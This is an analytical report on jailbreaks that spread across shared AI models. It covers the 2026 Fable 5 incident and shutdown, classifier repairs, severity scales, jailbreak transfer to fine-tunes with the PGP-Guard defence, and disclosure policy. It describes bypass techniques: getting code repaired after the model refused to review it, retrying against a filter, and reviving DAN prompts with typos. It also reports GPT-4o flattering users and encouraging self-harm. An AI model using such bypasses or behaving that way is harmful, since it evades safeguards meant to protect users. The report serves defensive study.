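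The table shows what some affected services lost and which models they said were still available. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves Amazon's notice, and GitHub (2026) added its own to the post that had announced Fable 5's arrival.

| Service | What it lost | Models still available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and developer service | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All others; error message recommended Opus 4.8 |
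| Amazon Bedrock | Both models, in all regions | All others, including Opus 4.8 |
| GitHub Copilot | Fable 5, in every Copilot product | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 |
| APIYI | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 |

Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must also have lost Fable 5, since Anthropic later promised to restore it there. The evidence for Microsoft 365 Copilot is weaker and comes from a consultant's account in HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), which mentions losing some access.

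The interruption was broad but may have been mild for many users. No product had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days. GitHub had planned to offer the model in ten places, from code editors to its phone app, but was still rolling it out gradually, and business customers got it only if an administrator switched it on.

The fallbacks were also Claude models. Deployers that followed the advice to use Opus 4.8 moved from one shared model to another, so their products kept working but still had a common point of failure.

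Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's description of the damage as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion employed Canadian developers in Canada, so even an order enforced only against foreigners would have affected it. But it had an incentive to stress its losses because it was seeking a court order, and it had been able to use Fable 5 for three days at most.

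None of these accounts mentions an attack on a deployer's product. The deployers lost Fable 5 because of how the government and Anthropic responded to the report, and they all lost it at the same time, as in the fully shared case of the earlier calculation. A weakness in a hosted model can therefore interrupt many products even if nobody exploits it in any of them.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

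Amazon does not appear to have published its researchers' report. The most detailed outside description is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

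The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass. People who defend software need a model to repair flaws, explain why the repairs matter and write tests for them. In her view, no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse for defenders. Willison quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said that Anthropic was not paying her, though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

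Anthropic emphasized how little the jailbreak had unlocked. On 12 June, it described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June, it named some of those models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its 12 June statement had not mentioned this. All eight other models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

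Anthropic's results suggest that these models have similar abilities, but don't show that the jailbreak transferred or that the models share a weakness in their safeguards. If a model finds a flaw for anyone who asks, a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of other security experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 15 June. They wrote that the findings could be reproduced in several commercial and open models, and that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

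The government has explained the restriction mainly through interviews, a social media post and testimony, and doesn't seem to have published a technical assessment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

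Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already strained. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any such threat.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the clearest official account at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, though he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said that other departments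 had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before the order and those used after it, and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order is harder to explain, though even strong safeguards may be too weak if the model is dangerous enough.

The underlying disagreement may have been over how to judge the jailbreak. Anthropic judged it by what it had produced, which both the company and Moussouris considered ordinary defensive work. Officials seem to have worried more about what else a determined attacker could get from the same model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

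That worry had some basis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which reports that before the release the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks, and FAR.AI found none in its July tests that met its own threshold.

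Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, since it wanted its product back on sale. It also ran the detailed comparisons with other models and chose which models to include. Amazon competes with Anthropic in some areas, but it also owns a stake in the company and sells access to Fable 5, so the shutdown hurt its own business. Published descriptions of the jailbreak also differ. Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's claim that the output was routine, but CNAS wrote that the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown relays press reports of a more serious concern, that the bypass gave unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Outsiders can't determine how serious the jailbreak was without seeing the report.

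### A repair made in one place

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

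The model also returned to Amazon's service on 1 July, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed. It was back in GitHub Copilot by 16 July, when GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) recorded a fault there. Legion's lawsuit ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

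In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Because the classifier runs alongside the hosted model, deployers did not have to retrain or install anything. A provider can't apply this kind of fix to weights that other people have already downloaded.

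The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and the company gives neither the number of attempts nor any results for reworded versions of the technique, both of which could matter. After OpenAI blocked the old DAN prompts on GPT-3.5, adding random typing errors made many of them work again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, since repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and Anthropic monitors Fable 5 for misuse.

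The repair inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Even a small increase could be noticeable, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every attack.

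Deployers also have to handle these refusals in their software. According to AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, a blocked request on Amazon's service returns the usual success code, with a separate field marking the answer as a refusal. A product that checks only for error codes could leave its user with no answer or an incomplete one. AWS tells customers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome and warns that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

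Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms at least partly support this. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic can also loosen a safeguard centrally. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that make the biology classifier block many fewer harmless requests, but they do not apply to the cybersecurity classifier.

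### A proposed severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. CERT/CC's 2025 note on two widely shared jailbreaks left the severity score blank. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

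The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
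| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

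Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner can detect it.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably score CJS-0 too, since weaker models could already produce the same results. Officials who thought it offered a way to reach Mythos-level abilities would have scored the capability gain higher. Using the scale, both sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests they both trusted to settle the argument.

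Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft, and no finished version seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In late June, CNAS had proposed a similar scale with four criteria. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent tasks.

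Neither proposal includes a score for how many models a jailbreak works on, or how many products depend on the affected model. Anthropic's "breadth" criterion measures how universal a jailbreak is across hacking tasks, not how well it transfers between models. A jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might receive a lower score for capability gain if assessors counted the other four jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools, and Anthropic's description of that criterion leaves open whether they should. CNAS does recommend that US agencies reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, which would show how far it transfers.

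## Who can repair a shared weakness

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every customer at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do this once someone has downloaded them, and a deployer can repair only its own product.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

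| Who makes the repair | What they can change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Weights, filters, monitoring and access | Every customer using the repaired version |
| Publisher of open weights | The next release | Deployers who download it and redo their own fine-tuning |
| Deployer | Its own fine-tuning, system prompt, filters and tools | Its own users |

### Why a new release doesn't repair old fine-tunes

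If the publisher of a parent model with weights $\theta$ releases a repaired version with weights $\theta'$, a company's existing fine-tune still has weights $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change from its own training. To benefit, the company has to fine-tune $\theta'$ on its own data and test the result. The training may be the quicker part, since Tan and colleagues needed only about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model. If the company built on somebody else's fine-tune, it has to either wait for that developer to update or start again from the new parent.

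Model merging may offer a shortcut. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) describes it as adding up the weight changes of several models descended from the same parent. A deployer could in principle treat the publisher's repair as one of those changes and use $\theta+\delta+(\theta'-\theta)$. The repair might not survive the addition, so the deployer would still have to test the merged model.

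A publisher can also release a filter with its weights, and a deployer can install the filter without retraining anything. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can switch the filter off. This is a serious problem if the person running the model wants harmful answers, though that person can also fine-tune the refusals away and hardly needs a jailbreak. A deployer that wants protection will leave the filter on, and its users can't remove it.

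### Customers on old versions of a hosted model

A repair to a hosted model may not reach everyone either. Providers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model so that their products' behaviour doesn't change without warning. If the provider puts the repair into the weights of a new version, these customers don't get it until they upgrade.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, most jailbreak attempts worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the November version. A product that stayed on the June version would have remained exposed unless OpenAI protected that version separately.

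The provider can work around this by placing a filter in front of all its versions, including fine-tunes it hosts for customers, or by retiring the old version and forcing everyone to move. But a new version may respond differently to a system prompt that the deployer spent months adjusting. A deployer that pins a version therefore needs to ask whether the provider's security repairs apply to that version.

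### What a deployer can do about inherited jailbreaks

Deployers of open models can't rely on anyone else to repair their fine-tunes, so they depend on their own defences. Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences and a new one, PGP-Guard, against their stronger attack. The table gives transfer success rates in per cent, averaged over five fine-tunes of each parent.

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B | All eight parents |
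|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 76 |
| Example refusals before each request | 67.4 | 74.0 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 70 |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 64.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 | 70 |
| Refusals added to the training data | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 51.6 | 65 |
| Intent examples added to the training data | 58.8 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 60 |
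| Circuit breaker | 54.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 | 59 |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 23.4 | 26 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and the filter rejected prompts that scored above 150. The filter had no effect because the attack produces fairly natural sentences. It might still help against meaningless suffixes, which usually score much higher.

The two defences that only add instructions took almost no effort to install but had almost no effect. Adding 1,000 refusals of harmful requests to the training data helped somewhat more, as did adding 1,000 examples labelled with the intent behind a request. The best existing defence, the circuit breaker, trains an adapter to disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful. Even with the circuit breaker, more than half of the prompts still worked on both the parent and the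 average fine-tune.

None of the six was a filter that checks the model's answers. Unit 42 had found such filters very effective against one conversation tactic, and these results don't show that a deployer with good ones would be equally exposed.

### PGP-Guard's secret changes to the parent

To apply PGP-Guard, a deployer changes the parent model's weights once, before fine-tuning, in a way that should leave every answer the same. The deployer keeps the details of the change as a secret key and fine-tunes the altered copy as usual. The attacker has only the public version of the parent.

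One change reorders the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs). Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the numbers, the deployer replaces the weights with

$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^{\top}$$

where $b_1$ is a set of constants added after the first multiplication. The second matrix undoes the shuffle, so the layer's output is unchanged.

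The other change rescales the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These layers compare "queries" with "keys" by multiplying them, so the deployer can double a query and halve the matching key without changing the result. PGP-Guard does this with random factors throughout the model, and does the same to another pair of matrices in each attention layer.

Wei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *One Leak Away*, designed these changes to stop people from merging a company's published fine-tune into their own models. They applied the changes after fine-tuning. At that stage the changes can't protect against jailbreaks, because the model gives the same answers as it did before them.

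### Where the protection could come from

Tan and colleagues attribute PGP-Guard's success to the altered parent having a different internal representation from the public one, which they say prevents an attacker from directly exploiting the public parent's weaknesses. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a jailbreak is a piece of text, and if the altered parent responds to every text as the public parent does, every jailbreak for one works on the other. The two changes also preserve the activations passed between layers, which the attack's probes read, and alter only values inside the layers.

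Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, and reordering the weights shouldn't contribute to it. *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms* (2024) proves that Adam, a widely used training method, treats weights the same way whatever their order. If fine-tuning starts from a shuffled parent model, each step is a shuffled version of the step it would otherwise have taken. The finished model therefore gives the same answers as one fine-tuned from the unshuffled parent, apart from rounding errors.

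Rescaling is different. Suppose that one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$ affect the model only through their product, and that $g$ is the slope of the training error with respect to that product. One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the product to

$$(q-\eta gk)(k-\eta gq)\approx qk-\eta g\,(q^2+k^2)$$

With $q=k=1$, the product moves by $2\eta g$. With $q=2$ and $k=0.5$, the product starts at the same value but moves by $4.25\eta g$, more than twice as far. Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount whatever its slope, which would reduce this gap, but the second product would still move about 25% further. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that gradient descent tends to perform poorly on one common type of network when rescaling makes the weights on either side of a unit very unequal.

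PGP-Guard might therefore work by making fine-tuning move the attention weights further from the parent's, or in other directions. Training faster or for longer should also move the weights further, but it may not give a deployer the same protection. When Tan and colleagues varied the speed and length of training on one Llama2-7B fine-tune, the attack's success rate stayed roughly level.

PGP-Guard's effect is also puzzlingly large. If it only removed what a fine-tune inherits from its parent, the attack should still work about as well as it does between unrelated models. But prompts from a fine-tune's own parent succeeded 26% of the time on average with PGP-Guard, while even the least effective source in Tan and colleagues' cross-model tests averaged about 37%. Something else seems to be making these fine-tunes harder to attack.

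The altered parent may not behave exactly like the original. The Llama models record a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, so rescaling cancels out only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor. The formula in *One Leak Away* omits this condition. If the researchers' code drew every factor independently, it would have changed the parent's answers, and fine-tuning would have had to repair the damage. Their checks of ordinary performance show no sign of serious damage. On school mathematics, the Llama2-7B fine-tune scored 29.3% with PGP-Guard and 28.3% without it. With PGP-Guard, the share of its code with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other.

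A few simple experiments would narrow this down. Prompts developed on the public parent should work just as often on the altered parent before any fine-tuning. Reordering alone should leave the transfer success rate near 69.6%, while rescaling alone should cause the whole fall. Tan and colleagues report defence results only for the two changes together. Attacking the protected fine-tunes directly would also help show whether they resist all jailbreaks better or only those developed on the parent.

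### How much depends on the secret

Tan and colleagues did test an attacker who guesses a key at random, applies it to the public parent, fine-tunes the result and uses it to develop prompts. They made ten attempts for each of three parents, each taking about 12 processor-hours, and recorded the best result for each fine-tuning task. These best results averaged 29.9%, compared with about 25% for the original attack on the same parents' protected fine-tunes. Taking the best of ten would raise the average somewhat even if guessing didn't help.

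Testing random guesses provides little evidence about whether the key must stay secret, though. A better test would give the attacker the correct key. If the attack still failed, the protection would come from the altered training, and the deployer wouldn't need to keep the key secret.

The researchers acknowledge that someone with the protected model's weights could work out an approximate key, as Wei and colleagues had shown, so PGP-Guard is meant for companies that keep their fine-tunes private. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) examines weaknesses in the same family of secret changes when companies use them to prevent merging.

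To use PGP-Guard, a deployer with an existing fine-tune would have to retrain it from an altered parent. Because the alterations are designed to make merging fail, the deployer would also have to apply its key to any later repair from the publisher before merging it. For now, the results are a good reason to investigate rescaling further, but the explanation is too uncertain for a company to rely on the method alone.

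### Finding the people to warn

Software security already has a procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for flaws that affect many companies. The finder tells the affected suppliers privately, they prepare a repair, and the public learns the details afterwards. CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued for extending the practice to machine learning but warned that it could not be adopted unchanged.

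Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a repair has worked. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting flaws in AI models, notes that models respond probabilistically and have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A model's provider can usually show only that an attack works less often, whereas a software supplier can often show that it no longer works at all. Whoever found the flaw may reasonably disagree with the provider about whether the reduction is enough.

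The other difficulty is finding everyone affected. With a hosted model, whoever finds the weakness can tell the provider, which knows its customers. With open weights, the publisher may not know who has built on them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that label each report and send it to organisations subscribed to that label, so that Meta, for example, could follow everything labelled "Llama 3.3". Deployers could subscribe to their parent model's label in the same way, and nobody would need a complete list of them. But a deployer has to know its model's ancestry to choose the right label, and most models on Hugging Face have no listed parent.

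According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, FLARE-AI can now pass reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Integrators need to be included because a deployer that has fine-tuned open weights may be the only one able to repair its product. Reaching thousands of smaller deployers would be much harder than reaching the eight chat services listed in CERT/CC's 2025 note on two shared jailbreaks, and even that note left it unclear which services had been repaired.

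Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, do little to fill the gap. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to join (Help Net Security, 2026, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*).

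The public programme covers text that hijacks an agent, if the attack works at least half the time. ITPro's *Open AI targets AI misuse crackdown with new bug bounty program* adds that a flaw must be in an active OpenAI product and have clear steps to fix it. These conditions make sense for a company paying to repair its own products, but they give a researcher no reason to check whether the same attack works on a competitor's model. An attack that succeeds one time in five also wouldn't qualify, although an attacker can repeat it until it works.

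### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from other writing on this subject. Under the Act, a company that builds a product on another company's model is usually the provider of an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. The developer of the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

Article 53 requires model developers to give up-to-date documentation of their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. That documentation should arguably include a known and lasting weakness, but the article doesn't expressly require a warning about each new jailbreak. It also exempts models under free and open-source licences unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows the same exemption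 in the code written to help developers comply. Small open models like those Tan and colleagues attacked could be exempt if their licences are permissive enough. Article 53 would then not require their developers to send the documentation to the companies that most need it because they have to make their own repairs.

The Act's other route is incident reporting. Article 73, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, they have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if it may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

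These duties begin too late to give early warning. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), state that the Act doesn't require anyone to report incidents that aren't serious. A researcher's demonstration that one jailbreak works on fifty companies' fine-tunes would probably not have to be reported until somebody used the jailbreak to cause serious harm. Even then, the report would go to an authority and not to the other forty-nine companies.

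The duty may also apply to few systems so far. The Future of Life Institute says the duty starts on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Developers of models with systemic risk can also sign the code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, and this commitment also covers only serious incidents, so developers decide how to handle most newly discovered jailbreaks.

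### Warning deployers without helping attackers

A warning gives deployers time to act but may also tell attackers where to look. Suppose that $n$ deployers share a weakness and that attackers have a chance $p$ of finding it by themselves. A warning leads a share $f$ of the deployers to repair their products in time, but raises the chance that attackers have a working jailbreak to $q$. The expected number of deployers exposed to an attack is $pn$ without the warning and $q(1-f)n$ with it, so the warning helps if

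$$q(1-f)<p$$

Publishing the working prompt raises $q$ to 100%, so if $p$ is 40%, publishing helps only if more than 60% of deployers respond in time. A warning that names the affected parent but withholds the prompt might raise $q$ only to 50%, and would then help if more than 20% responded in time.

Someone who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model usually does best to tell the provider and wait before publishing it. Once the provider repairs the model, nearly every customer is protected, and publication does little harm except to those still on old versions. The wait needs a limit, because attackers may find the jailbreak in the meantime and a provider without a deadline may be slow to act.

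With open weights, the copies will never all be safe at once, so waiting until they are would mean never warning anyone. Secrecy also achieves less, because attackers can search the parent model themselves. After setup, Tan and colleagues' method took about three minutes per prompt on Llama2-7B. If attackers are almost certain to find something anyway, $p$ is already close to 1, and even a modest response justifies an early warning. A coordinator can still keep the working prompts private and share them only with deployers who want to test their models.

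That compromise suits adversarial suffixes better than role-play jailbreaks. A coordinator can announce that a suffix works on models derived from a particular base model without revealing the string. But if the weakness is a kind of story that works on many models, a description clear enough for a deployer to test may also be clear enough for an attacker to use.
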